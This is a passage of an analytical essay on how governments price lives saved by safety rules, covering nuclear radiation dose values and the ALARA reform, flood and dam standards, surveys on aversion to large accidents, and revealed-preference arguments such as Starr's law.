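| Price per person-rem | Where it applies | Ceiling per cancer death prevented |
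|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Equipment to reduce routine releases from reactors, since 1975 | $1.7 million |
| $2,000 | NRC cost-benefit analyses from 1995 | $3.4 million |
| $4,000 | Alternative value in post-Fukushima analyses | $6.9 million |
| $5,200 | NRC cost-benefit analyses under the 2022 revision | $9.0 million |
| $11,000 | One Energy Department project, for its own workers | $19 million |

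The $1,000 figure is still in the regulations. Once a reactor's routine releases are small enough, its owner doesn't have to buy more treatment equipment if that would cost over $1,000 per person-rem avoided among people within 50 miles. At least one nuclear rule therefore stops requiring spending above about an eighth of the current American VSL of $14.2 million for each life saved. The Energy Department project uses a higher figure partly because a worker who reaches the dose limit has to stop work, and the project must train a replacement. So a high price per person-rem doesn't necessarily reflect a high value of life.

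None of these figures shows what nuclear safety as a whole costs per life saved. They leave out the measures the NRC orders regardless of cost, and the original design rules, which determine how much concrete and how many backup systems a plant needs. They also leave out the cost of delays while a regulator reviews the plans.

In his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*, the physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that stricter regulation since the early 1970s had cost $2.5 billion per life saved. He divided the added construction cost of $2 billion per plant by the 0.8 deaths it would prevent over the plant's lifetime, a figure based on the Reactor Safety Study's predictions.

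Both the cost and the number of deaths prevented are doubtful. Construction costs also rose because of high interest rates, poor management and changes that had little to do with safety, and nobody has a reliable way to separate these causes. The prediction of 0.8 deaths may be too low, since actual core melts have been more frequent than the Reactor Safety Study estimated. If the true number were ten times higher, the cost would fall to $250 million per life. Cohen's figure also leaves out the property that stricter rules saved. The $2.5 billion figure therefore deserves little confidence, but even with generous corrections it stays well above any VSL, so it is reasonable to believe that the last improvements to American plants in the 1980s were a very expensive way to save lives.

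In 2017, a British team led by Philip Thomas used a different method to judge what governments did after accidents, comparing the cost of relocating people with what it would be worth paying for the life expectancy they gained by moving. In the worst-affected town near Fukushima, staying would have shortened residents' lives by less than three months on average, and by this test the government shouldn't have relocated anyone for the long term. This is better evidence of overspending on a specific measure than Cohen's, because the researchers could use measured contamination. But officials had to decide within days, before anyone knew how far the contamination would spread.

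### Does a tiny dose kill anyone?

All these estimates depend on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero. Analysts can add up doses only because of this assumption. If 0.1 rem did no harm, most of the person-rem in a typical analysis would be harmless, and the cost per life saved would be many times higher.

Studies of exposed people can't settle the matter at low doses, because cancer is so common. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, or around 20,000 in a group of 100,000, and chance alone would typically move that total by more than 100. If each person in the group received one rem, the model would predict 58 extra deaths, too few to detect. Researchers therefore extrapolate from higher doses, such as those of the atomic bomb survivors. Even under the linear model, the slope is uncertain. Using the Environmental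 Protection Agency's 90 percent confidence interval, the price could be anywhere from $2,500 to $9,000 per person-rem.

Some critics go further and argue that low doses of radiation are good for people. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions based on this idea because no authoritative scientific body supported it as a basis for regulation.

### The American reform

In May 2025 President Trump, who wanted to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. His order described as flawed both the linear model and the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which is closely related to the British ALARP test. ALARA requires operators to make every reasonable effort to reduce doses, even when they are already below the legal limit. The Energy Department dropped the principle before the NRC acted (McDermott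 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

The NRC's July 2026 proposal is more cautious about the science than the order was. The agency found no alternative to the linear model that was ready for use in regulation. It also concluded that the evidence didn't support a simple limit below which doses would count as safe. It cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that a threshold for cancer, if there is one, is no higher than 1 rem, while the limit for workers is 5 rem a year.

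But the NRC did propose to remove ALARA from its regulations. It argued that "reasonable" had lost its meaning in practice because operators had come to feel they should adopt any available way of reducing dose. The amounts they were willing to spend per person-rem varied widely and were generally well above the NRC's own price. NRC chairman Ho Nieh gave the example of a company that is designing a new reactor and can't tell how much shielding will satisfy an inspector (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). Under the proposal, operators would instead have to take specified precautions as doses rise toward the limit.

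The general dose limits would stay the same, although operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases. Those limits are loose by the NRC's own risk figure. A member of the public who received the full 0.1 rem allowed each year would have about a 1 in 17,000 annual risk of fatal cancer, 29 times the agency's safety goal for people near a plant. A worker at the 5-rem limit would have a risk of about 1 in 350. Actual doses are mostly far lower, partly because of ALARA. The NRC expects its remaining rules and the industry's habits to keep doses low.

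The NRC estimated that the change would save surprisingly little, $9.5 million a year for the whole industry and about $1 million for regulators. Existing operators could carry on as before. At the NRC's own value of $5,200 per person-rem, $10.5 million is worth about 2,000 person-rem, or slightly more than one cancer death a year. If the change increased total doses by more than that, the harm would outweigh the savings. Adjusting the $5,200 for inflation would lower this break-even point. Supporters hope for larger benefits that the estimate omits, such as cheaper new reactors. If excessive caution about radiation has been adding billions to the cost of nuclear plants, either ALARA accounts for little of that cost or the NRC's estimate omits most of the savings.

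The rule was still not final in late August, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). The NRC had scheduled the final version for 23 November 2026, the deadline in Trump's order.

### The British reform

Britain's taskforce on nuclear regulation similarly concluded in November 2025 that the country had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear plants, and that regulators and companies often pursued risk reductions whose cost was out of proportion to their benefit. British officials value preventing a death at a little over £2 million, and HSE doubles this for cancer. The gross disproportion test can multiply the result by up to ten, which raises the spending ceiling to more than £40 million per cancer death prevented. The taskforce prefers a plain proportionality test, which would bring the ceiling closer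 to £4 million.

Its best-known example concerns protecting fish rather than preventing human deaths. The owner of Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in southwest England, is spending about £700 million to protect fish from the cooling-water intakes. The taskforce calculated that this would save less than one salmon a year, along with several hundred fish of other species. EDF, the French company building the plant, says that British rules forced it to make 7,000 changes to a design already in use elsewhere, which added 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. We can't calculate what those changes cost per life saved without an estimate of how many deaths they will prevent.

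The savings from the government's promised legal definition of gross disproportion will depend on the factor it sets. A law that kept a factor of ten for serious public risks would mostly confirm what inspectors already do, while a factor close to one would hold British nuclear plants to roughly the same standard as an American backfit that has to pass the cost-benefit test.

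## Whether governments pay more per life to prevent mass-fatality events

British inspectors can ask a nuclear operator to spend more than £40 million per cancer death prevented, about twenty times what the government will spend to prevent a road death. That figure reflects a doubling for cancer and a gross disproportion factor. Both could apply equally to a hazard that kills people one at a time, so the gap does not by itself show that the government pays more per life to prevent disasters.

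A government might show special concern about disasters in how it writes its limits or in how much it spends per life saved. Voters might want it to do either, both or neither. The evidence differs for limits, spending and public opinion, and a steep limit line is weak evidence about the other two.

### How heavily the rules weight large accidents

If a regulator treats an accident that kills N people as equivalent to N^α separate deaths, each victim counts N^(α − 1) times as much as someone who dies alone. α is the slope of the limit line on an F-N graph.

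| Rule | α | Change in the weight of each death if the toll rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch limit line for chemical plants and floods | 2 | 100 times as much |
| Trial proposal by the NRC's advisers, 1980 | 1.2 | 2.5 times as much |
| American dam limits, from 10 to 1,000 deaths | 1 | No change |
| British nuclear boundary above 100 deaths, and the Bureau of Reclamation's dam limit above 1,000 | 0 | A hundredth as much |

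The steep Dutch line is far from universal. HSE calls an accident with 50 or more deaths intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, and British analysts usually extend that point into a line with a slope of one. Hong Kong's guideline for hazardous installations also has a slope of one up to 1,000 deaths, then drops vertically, so practically no frequency is low enough to make a deadlier accident acceptable. The Bureau of Reclamation's line instead becomes flat at 1,000 deaths, so the tolerable frequency stops falling as the death toll rises. These two cautious regulators presumably differ because Hong Kong can refuse a permit for a new gas depot, while the bureau already owns its dams.

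Rheinberger and Treich interpret any slope above one as catastrophe aversion by the regulator, but also complain that limit lines lack a good theoretical basis. Because a line tests only the worst point on a plant's curve, a plant can fail even though it causes fewer expected deaths than one that passes. Suppose a line allows N or more deaths at a frequency of 0.001/N a year. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in 50,000 years fails, although it causes just 0.002 expected deaths a year. Another plant could have accidents with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths, with its curve 10 percent below the line at each of those sizes. It passes, although it causes 0.0033 expected deaths a year.

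Standard cost-benefit analysis gives deaths in large accidents no extra weight, because analysts simply multiply the expected number of deaths by the VSL. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate this with an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One environmental problem is certain to kill 200 people, a second has an even chance of killing 400, and a third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Each causes 200 expected deaths, so at the American VSL, eliminating any one of them is worth $2.84 billion.

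Britain's railway inspectors add a modest premium in a different way. Under their rule of thumb, a safety measure can cost up to one to two times its benefits where the risk to each person is low, and up to three times if an accident could also have wider social consequences (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013, *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*).

### What a life costs across hazards

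People often infer a government's priorities from lists of what safety measures cost. The most famous list is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995). It contains published American estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to asbestos bans, adjusted where possible to a common definition, the net cost per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 in 1993 dollars. Medical measures had a median of $19,000, injury prevention $48,000, and control of toxic substances $2.8 million. Standards for radiation from nuclear plants cost $100 million or more, but they covered routine emissions, not meltdowns.

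Tammy Tengs and the policy analyst John Graham, who supervised this research, claimed that moving money from the expensive measures to the cheap ones would save 60,200 more American lives a year. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, pointed out that nobody was spending much of this money. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that no agency had put into force. No agency had even proposed the most expensive one, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study, the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11. Tengs answered that, according to experts she had interviewed, firms might have adopted some controls without any rule, but that is hard to believe of controls this expensive.

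Heinzerling also objected to how the researchers counted benefits. They discounted future years of life at 5 percent, so the last of 42 years saved counts as about an eighth of a year. They left out nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems. Some measures also appear more than once. Controlling arsenic from glass plants, for example, costs either $2.3 million or $51 million per year of life saved, depending on the analyst. Most of these objections concern the toxin figures, many of which are for measures the government declined to adopt, so the medians for medicine and injury prevention are more reliable.

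Some of the figures for dikes, retrofits and reactors need the same caution. The table sets them beside more ordinary risks, in 2025 dollars, after rough adjustments for inflation and at exchange rates of about $1.13 to the euro, $1.32 to the pound and $0.58 to the New Zealand dollar. The three medians assume 17 discounted years of life per death prevented, which is what 40 years come to at a 5 percent discount rate. (Cancer victims usually lose fewer years than that, so the toxin figure is probably too high.)

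| | Amount per statistical life | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| American medicine, early 1990s | $0.7 million | Median of published estimates |
| American injury prevention, early 1990s | $1.8 million | Median of published estimates |
| American toxin control, early 1990s | $110 million | Median, including many measures never adopted |
| British roads and railways | $3 million | Ceiling, before any disproportion factor |
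| Dutch roads | $4 million | Ceiling |
| American transport | $14.2 million | Ceiling |
| Dutch floods | $12 million | Ceiling |
| Dutch dikes outside the three priority regions | $190 million | Average for a program the government rejected |
| American dams below the risk limit | $142 million | Approximate ceiling in FERC's guidance |
| Retrofits in Whanganui and Wellington | $1 million to $2 million | Modeled average for each city |
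| Retrofits in Auckland | $30 million to $110 million | Modeled average for a mandate since dropped |
| American reactors, where cost counts | $12 million | Ceiling |
| British reactors | Over $50 million | Highest possible ceiling |
| American reactor rules of the 1970s and 1980s | $600 million to $6 billion | Bernard Cohen's average, with and without a tenfold correction |

There is little evidence that agencies place a higher value on preventing a death in a disaster when they do cost-benefit analysis. The United States uses a slightly lower value per life for reactors than for transport. The Dutch value per life for floods is almost three times the one for roads, but this may be because people lack control over dikes.

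The highest figures in the table are poor evidence for a premium. The Dutch government refused to pay $190 million per life, New Zealand has stopped requiring building owners in Auckland to pay, and Cohen's estimate was already doubtful. Toxin control costs about as much per life as the highest estimate for Auckland, even though the cancers it prevents kill people one at a time. A simpler explanation that fits all of these cases is that the cost per life rises as a hazard gets rarer, whether it would kill people together or separately.

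An agency could still be paying more per life to prevent mass-fatality events where no spending ceiling applies, as with American dams above the risk limit and reactor measures that the NRC considers necessary for adequate protection. But FERC's basic limit applies even to a dam that could kill only one person.

Britain's railways provide a cleaner test, because the same industry put separate values on large and small accidents.

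### British Rail's premium for large accidents

In 1994 British Rail began using two values for preventing a death. For accidents that victims had a good deal of control over, such as a fall from a platform, it used the road figure of £715,330. Where many people were at risk and had little control, or where the risk was already high, it used £2 million, or 2.8 times as much. This premium was only partly about the number of deaths, because the multiplier came from experienced decision-makers' judgments about six factors: lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, dread, blame falling on the railway, unfamiliarity with the risk, and whether the benefits went to people other than those at risk.

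A fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, and about half of all deaths on the London Underground were likely to occur in accidents that killed ten or more. In early 1994, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes held 30 group sessions for London Underground with people who used both the Underground and cars, as Jones-Lee and Spackman describe. Of the 222 who answered, 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate ones, and 67 percent disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich report that the 67 percent thought separate accidents were worse, but that overstates the result, since someone who thought the two equally bad would also disagree.

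The participants then chose between two safety programs, one to prevent small accidents and one to prevent large ones, that would cost the same and prevent the same number of deaths. Forty-six percent preferred the small-accident program, 23 percent preferred the large-accident program, and 31 percent thought the two equally good. The researchers asked those with a preference how many small accidents the small-accident program would have to prevent for the two programs to be equally good.

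Averaging such answers is harder than it looks. If half of a group values A at twice B, and the other half values B at twice A, the group is evenly split. Yet the mean ratio of A to B is 1.25, and so is the mean ratio of B to A. The researchers later switched to a method that gives each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other a fraction, and then divides one average score by the other. By this method, preventing a death in a large Underground accident was worth only 0.79 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. (The simple mean had given 0.98.)

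One reason, which emerged in discussion, was that many participants doubted money could do much to prevent large accidents, since each has its own unpredictable cause. Someone can believe that without thinking the deaths matter less, so the true ratio may be closer to one.

Later surveys had similar results. In 1998, only 20 percent of 130 people thought the possibility of large accidents was a valid reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, a follow-up survey put the figure at 23 percent. The rail industry dropped its premium in 2003. A much larger pair of surveys in 2006, with almost 3,000 people, did find a premium for large accidents, but only of 11 to 18 percent. The victim's behavior mattered far more. Respondents valued preventing the death of a drunk passenger who fell from a platform only a third as much as preventing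 the death of a responsible passenger in a train accident.

These surveys compare one kind of death with another, so they don't depend on the official British value of preventing a road death. That value has much weaker support, from a 1997 survey of 167 people. The researchers thought that people couldn't sensibly price a tiny change in their risk of dying, so they asked two easier questions: how much people would pay to avoid a certain moderate injury, or accept as compensation for it, and what risk of death they would accept in a treatment that cured it. Combining the answers gives a value for the risk of death. With one common assumption about how people value money, the average was £2.98 million. Removing two extreme answers cut it to £1.26 million, and the median was £460,000. The government settled on about £1 million.

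As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise with an extra step that started from a milder injury. This gave averages about eight times as high, or 60 to 70 percent higher after they removed fifteen extreme answers. In 2015 Philip Thomas, who later led the study of relocation after Fukushima, and a colleague argued that the survey could not support the official value. The researchers rejected the criticism. Jones-Lee and Spackman had already conceded that the results of the check were "far from ideal", but argued that the direct method is more reliable because the extra step compounds people's errors. They also argued that anything from £0.75 million to £1.25 million would fit the findings. That is a fair defense of a rough number, but it is less reassuring when rules multiply the number by ten.

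### Experiments on large and small accidents

Psychologists and economists have put similar choices to people outside the railways. In 1984, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 percent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though the other option would have reduced expected deaths by 10 percent.

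Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, notes that many agencies give large accidents extra weight on the public's behalf, without evidence that the public wants this. He gave lay people and hazard experts two tasks involving 1 to 100 deaths, and neither group showed extra aversion to large accidents. He estimated an α of 0.84 from choices about road accidents, which means that a hundredfold increase in the death toll roughly halves the weight of each death.

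The review by Rheinberger and Treich lists 19 results from such studies. In 13, people preferred the option with the wider range of possible death tolls, which the review calls catastrophe acceptance. Three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

This tally makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because some of the experiments mainly test something else. In one by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, a disease threatens 100 islanders and serum is short. Participants could give everyone the same small dose, leaving each person with a 10 percent chance of dying, or give all the serum to half the islanders, leaving them with a 5 percent chance and the others with 15 percent. The expected number of deaths is ten either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. The review counts this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the death toll more variable, but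 the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 without. Participants could hardly have noticed that difference, and were almost certainly choosing the fairer option.

This example reflects a general conflict between equalizing risks and avoiding large death tolls. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that when risks are independent, sharing them more equally makes the death toll more variable, so a regulator can't fully achieve both goals.

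People's choices also depend on how the options are worded, and a majority that reverses with the wording is weak support for any policy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, 78 percent preferred the gamble. In a later study that described both deaths and survivors, 43 percent chose the certain option.

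One exception, a study of 22 senior French officials, found strong catastrophe aversion, but the officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about their jobs. In Sweden, about 40 percent of public administrators preferred to avoid large accidents, about 40 percent preferred to avoid small ones, and the rest had no preference. Another study found catastrophe aversion in choices about nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths, where participants considered the size of the accident but not its probability.

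None of these experiments involved decisions about real deaths. Only four of the 19 results involve more than 1,000 deaths. Three of those four point toward catastrophe acceptance, including one from Sunstein with tolls of up to 200 million. The exception is the nuclear study. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people become numb to large numbers, so that an accident with 1,000 deaths feels less than ten times as bad as one with 100. If so, the answers may be better evidence of the limits of imagination than of what people would want on reflection.

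### Sunstein and Posner on extreme losses

Sunstein thinks governments should give extreme losses extra weight whatever people say in surveys. Losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population when he wrote, would in his view be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. He worries that such a risk would in practice get the lowest priority of his three problems, because people neglect disasters that are very unlikely. (Elsewhere he argues that rich countries spend too much on unlikely risks that the public happens to fear, so he isn't calling for more spending on every dreaded hazard.)

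His argument is most convincing where the deaths would destroy something the survivors need. The American president and vice president don't fly together. Flying separately nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them dies in a crash, but the country badly needs one of them alive. The economist Thomas Schelling described a case that favors flying together. A family of four must choose among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which one. Each person has a one-in-four chance of boarding it however they divide themselves, but if they fly together, none will be left to mourn the others.

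Whether it is worse for people to die together depends on what happens to those who remain. A country of millions can lose 30 or even 1,000 people and keep its courts, hospitals and government, but it probably couldn't if it lost two-thirds of its population. Rheinberger and Treich make a similar point about asteroids, which could destroy the courts and insurers that would otherwise compensate victims. The railway passengers and Sunstein may therefore both be right, because they were considering very different kinds of loss.

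The judge Richard Posner valued preventing human extinction in the year 2100 at $336 quadrillion, by multiplying a projected population of 12 billion by $28 million per person. He deliberately chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. The total is about 3,000 times the world's current annual output, but it is meant to be multiplied by small probabilities. For example, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $336 million.

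The $28 million is the weak point, because Posner's premium for extinction is his own judgment. A VSL comes from what people pay for small changes in their own risk while the rest of society carries on, and no market or survey shows how much to add for human extinction. Others think even his total is much too low, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that most of the loss would be the future generations who would never live.

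### Dread, blame and concentrated losses

Since the number of deaths explains so little, dread may be why governments spend heavily in some cases. It helps explain why HSE doubles the value of preventing a cancer death, and perhaps why the nuclear survey found catastrophe aversion when Rheinberger's survey about roads did not. But British researchers found that although people dread a rail accident considerably more than a road accident, they would pay little extra to prevent one, possibly because the chance of dying on a train is already so low.

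The role of blame is harder to judge. After a single disaster, investigators and newspapers can trace one decision and name one official, which should make regulators more careful about large accidents than the public wants them to be. The French officials fit this explanation, but the participants in one of Rheinberger's experiments don't. They held the planner accountable for repeated small accidents and tended to attribute rare large ones to chance.

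Concentrated economic loss probably matters most for floods and reactors. Suppose a safety measure costs $40 million and prevents a 1 in 1,000 chance of a core melt that would kill 100 people and do $39 billion of damage, about as much as each melt at Fukushima. The measure prevents 0.1 expected deaths and $39 million of expected damage. Counting only the deaths, it costs $400 million per life, or 28 times the American VSL. After deducting the prevented damage, it costs $10 million per life, less than the same government would spend to prevent a death on the road.

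## Whether standards reveal what a society is willing to pay

Dividing the cost of a safety measure by the number of deaths it prevents gives a price per life. Treating that price as evidence of what a society values requires a further argument, which economists call revealed preference, that people's choices show what things are worth to them. By this argument, a government that adopts a safety standard knows what it costs and how many deaths it will prevent, and could have chosen a laxer one. It must therefore value each death prevented at no less than the net cost of preventing it.

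A project that a government adopts gives only a lower limit on what it is willing to pay. A government that builds a dike for €5 million per death prevented might have been willing to pay €50 million. By the same logic, a project it rejects gives an upper limit, so rejected projects are just as useful as adopted ones.

### Starr's cubic law

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer a society's tolerance for risk from its accident statistics. He assumed that societies find an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, and that the preferences behind it last long enough to guide later decisions. He tentatively concluded that the acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also found that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those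 others impose on them.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got different laws. Doubling the benefit multiplied the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones. They fitted the involuntary curve to three points, after dropping a fourth to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Starr had also used miners' wages as evidence, because miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. He counted the whole wage as the benefit, although even a perfectly safe job pays something. When Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, the cubic curve relating miners' risk to their wages became a straight line.

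The benefits were also partly guesswork. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it, while the industry's sales suggested about $100. Under a cubic law, a tenfold error in the benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the whole gap he reported between voluntary and involuntary risks. (Starr had attached plenty of caveats, and Otway and Cohen mostly blamed the people who cited him without them.)

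In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with colleagues, challenged the assumption of an acceptable balance. They had asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought the current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little to do with the benefits they perceived. Only the risks they said they would accept rose with the benefits. If the members were typical, accident statistics show the risks people put up with, which may be higher than the risks they would choose. But the members could ask for lower risks without paying for them, so the survey can't show how much they would have paid. They also rated nine qualities of each risk. Two dimensions underlying these ratings helped predict how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. Fox-Glassman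 and Weber (2016) returned to those dimensions in *What makes risk acceptable?*.

Safety standards may provide very little information about the value of a life, even though they look like better evidence than accident statistics because somebody chose them deliberately.

### Getting back the number you put in

Kind's optimal standard of 1 in 13,700 for the area near Rotterdam assumes that preventing a death is worth €7 million, a figure from Kind's household survey. Anyone who uses the standard, the cost of the dikes and the property at risk to calculate the value of a life will therefore just get the survey figure back.

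A standard adds information about what a society is willing to pay only if it departs from the calculated optimum. Suppose parliament had seen Kind's figure and chosen 1 in 30,000 instead. The optimal return period is roughly proportional to total damage, so the damage would have to be 2.2 times Kind's estimate to justify that choice. Deaths make up about 60 percent of that estimate, and if the property is worth what Kind thought, each death would have to be valued at about €21 million.

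To measure how far a standard departs from the economic optimum, though, we need a reliable estimate of that optimum. Kind notes that a 2005 government study found the existing standards along the Rhine and Meuse economically efficient on average. His own study, a few years later, found them too low. The standards hadn't changed in between, so whether they appeared to depart from the optimum depended on which study's estimate was used.

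If the 1958 standard for Central Holland is read as a flood probability of 1 in 10,000, it is optimal under the Delta Committee's costs and interest rate only if a flood does about 2 billion guilders of damage. The committee estimated 24.2 billion. Property alone accounted for far more than 2 billion, so the implied value of a life is negative. But if the committee guessed correctly how well dikes survive overflow, the standard matches van Dantzig's optimum, and the implied value of a life is just the one he assumed.

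Specialists disagree about how he accounted for lives. *Economic optimization of flood prevention systems in the Netherlands* (Tsimopoulou, Kok and Vrijling, 2015) reports that the committee's analysis valued them as human capital, roughly what people would have earned. Bos and Zwaneveld report that he doubled the material damage instead, and his 1956 paper supports their account.

### What did the government think it was buying?

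The economist Jan Tinbergen came close to making the revealed-preference argument in 1954, as Bos and Zwaneveld recount. He estimated that the Delta Works, the dams across the sea inlets of the southwestern Netherlands, would cost the equivalent of €890 million. He then subtracted side benefits such as new land, shorter journeys and less salt damage to crops, which left €515 million. He called this the price the nation would pay for the security of life and property in the delta, and for extras such as room for Rotterdam to expand.

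To turn that price into a value per death, we need to know how often the sea would otherwise have flooded the region, and Tinbergen acknowledged that nobody knew. Suppose the dams prevent every repeat of the 1953 flood, which killed 1,836 people and did about €500 million of material damage, and that deaths and property are both discounted at the reduced rate of 2 percent. If such a flood would come once in 50 years on average, the avoided damage covers nearly the whole cost, and the government spent only about €8,000 per death prevented. At once in 100 years the figure is €290,000, and at once in 300 years it is €1.4 million. We don't know which frequency the ministers had in mind, so we can't say which of these prices they accepted.

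The cost also rose, eventually reaching about €5 billion, mainly because the government redesigned the largest dam after an intense public debate. To protect the saltwater environment and the fishing industry, engineers built a barrier across the Eastern Scheldt that closes only in storms. Most of the increase went to preserving the estuary, so dividing the final cost by the number of deaths prevented would misleadingly imply that the Dutch placed a much higher value on each life.

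In other cases, the property at risk is worth so much that the value placed on lives hardly affects the decision. In 2000, Dutch government economists studied ways to protect land along the lower rivers from extreme river flows. Three of the projects, which gave the rivers more room, would each cost €110 million to €150 million a year and avoid €1.04 billion a year in expected material damage. The study left out human suffering, and the benefits were still seven to nine times the costs, so even a government that placed no value on its citizens' lives would have had good reason to approve any of them.

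The argument also assumes that whoever sets the standard bears the cost. Dutch national and regional authorities pay for the dikes they have to reinforce, so they have a reason to weigh the cost. New Zealand's parliament, however, put most of the cost of its earthquake mandate on building owners, and the American nuclear industry paid for its own post-Fukushima equipment. A legislature can more easily set a strict standard when others pay for it. But Rheinberger and Treich point out that costs concentrated on one industry provoke strong opposition, and that an industry may gain control of its regulator. Regulation can therefore end up stricter or laxer than the public would choose if it knew the full cost.

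### Teton

Governments often write safety rules just after a disaster. The Dutch standards followed the 1953 flood, New Zealand's mandate followed the Christchurch earthquake, and the American orders for portable pumps followed the Fukushima accident. A price inferred from such rules may reflect how people felt just after the disaster.

The Bureau of Reclamation's Teton Dam in eastern Idaho failed on 5 June 1976, while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Water ran through cracks in the rock and washed out the dam's silt core. The flood killed 11 people. The dam had cost about $100 million to build, and the federal government paid more than $300 million to people who suffered losses. In 1978 Congress passed the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act, which authorized $100 million to make the bureau's existing dams safer. In 1984 Congress added $650 million and required the users of the water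 and power to repay 15 percent of the cost of new work.

The first $100 million spent on repairs is weak evidence about the value of a life, because avoiding damage claims could justify it alone. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation’s Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) counts one failure in about 10,300 dam-years up to 1976, among 365 dams and dikes. At that rate, the bureau would lose a dam about every 28 years. If each failure led to $300 million in claims, the expected cost would be $10.6 million a year, with a present value of about $300 million at a 3.5 percent discount rate. Spending $100 million on repairs would therefore have paid for itself if it prevented a third of the failures, without counting any deaths.

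Congress may have learned something from the Teton Dam failure in 1976 rather than just taken fright. Before Teton, the bureau had no failures in roughly 10,000 dam-years, but a failure rate as high as 1 in 3,400 per dam per year would still have produced such a record about one time in twenty. A standard way to estimate the rate of very rare events is to add half an event to the count, which gives about 1 in 21,000 a year before Teton and about 1 in 7,000 afterward. Tripling the estimated risk triples the expected benefit of a repair, so a large increase in spending could have been sensible.

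But Teton failed on first filling, and most of the bureau's other dams had survived their first filling decades earlier. Its failure was a good reason to check new designs more carefully, but a weaker reason to repair old dams unless the bureau had made similar mistakes when designing them.

The bureau's numerical limit came much later, in guidelines dated 1997. It chose 1 in 10,000 a year partly so that its dams would do better than its record up to Teton. By that reasoning alone, a second dam failure by 1976 would have supported a laxer limit of about 1 in 5,000. The bureau also cited similar limits in other countries and industries, though it conceded that documentation of the industrial ones was extremely hard to find. It considered cost but published no cost per life saved to justify the limit, which mostly reflects the bureau's own history and the limits used elsewhere.

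### Overreaction or correction

Rheinberger and Treich describe two opposing accounts of how governments respond to rare disasters. Cass Sunstein argues that the public overestimates the chance of events it dreads, and that politicians follow the public. The judge Stephen Breyer had earlier described a similar vicious circle in Congress's response to toxic waste. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor, argues instead that people neglect the rarest risks because they have no example to remember. This may explain Richard Posner's observation that policymakers respond less to potential catastrophes than to common dangers.

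Both accounts could be true of the same hazard at different times. After Fukushima, people living near a nuclear plant in China thought an accident there much more likely than before, and less acceptable. A researcher who inferred the value of a life from policy might get a figure that is too low before a disaster and too high just after one.

The optimum in Van Dantzig's formula doesn't depend on the present state of the dikes, which suggests a way to tell correction from overreaction after a disaster. If the disaster shows only that the dikes are weaker than everyone thought, the right response is to build them up quickly to the old target. Making the target stricter needs another reason, such as evidence that floods do more harm than expected.

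In 1939 the Dutch engineer Wemelsfelder concluded that the sea had a reasonable chance of exceeding its record level within a century. The Dutch response to the 1953 flood therefore looks like a late correction, since it addressed a danger he had already calculated. The American orders after Fukushima are harder to defend in this way because they also covered plants with little flood or earthquake risk.

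A government may relax a rule after calmer analysis or because memories have faded, so a later reversal doesn't settle whether the rule reflected what society was willing to pay. New Zealand narrowed its earthquake mandate even though the official value of a life had already quadrupled, which strengthened the case for the mandate on paper.

The most useful evidence would be two estimates of the cost per life saved by the same measure, made before and after the disaster. If the government now builds something it had refused to build, and the estimated cost per life saved has fallen because the risk turned out to be higher, the government has corrected an error. If the estimate hasn't changed, the government either values lives more highly now or is overreacting.

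### Standards that nobody reconsiders

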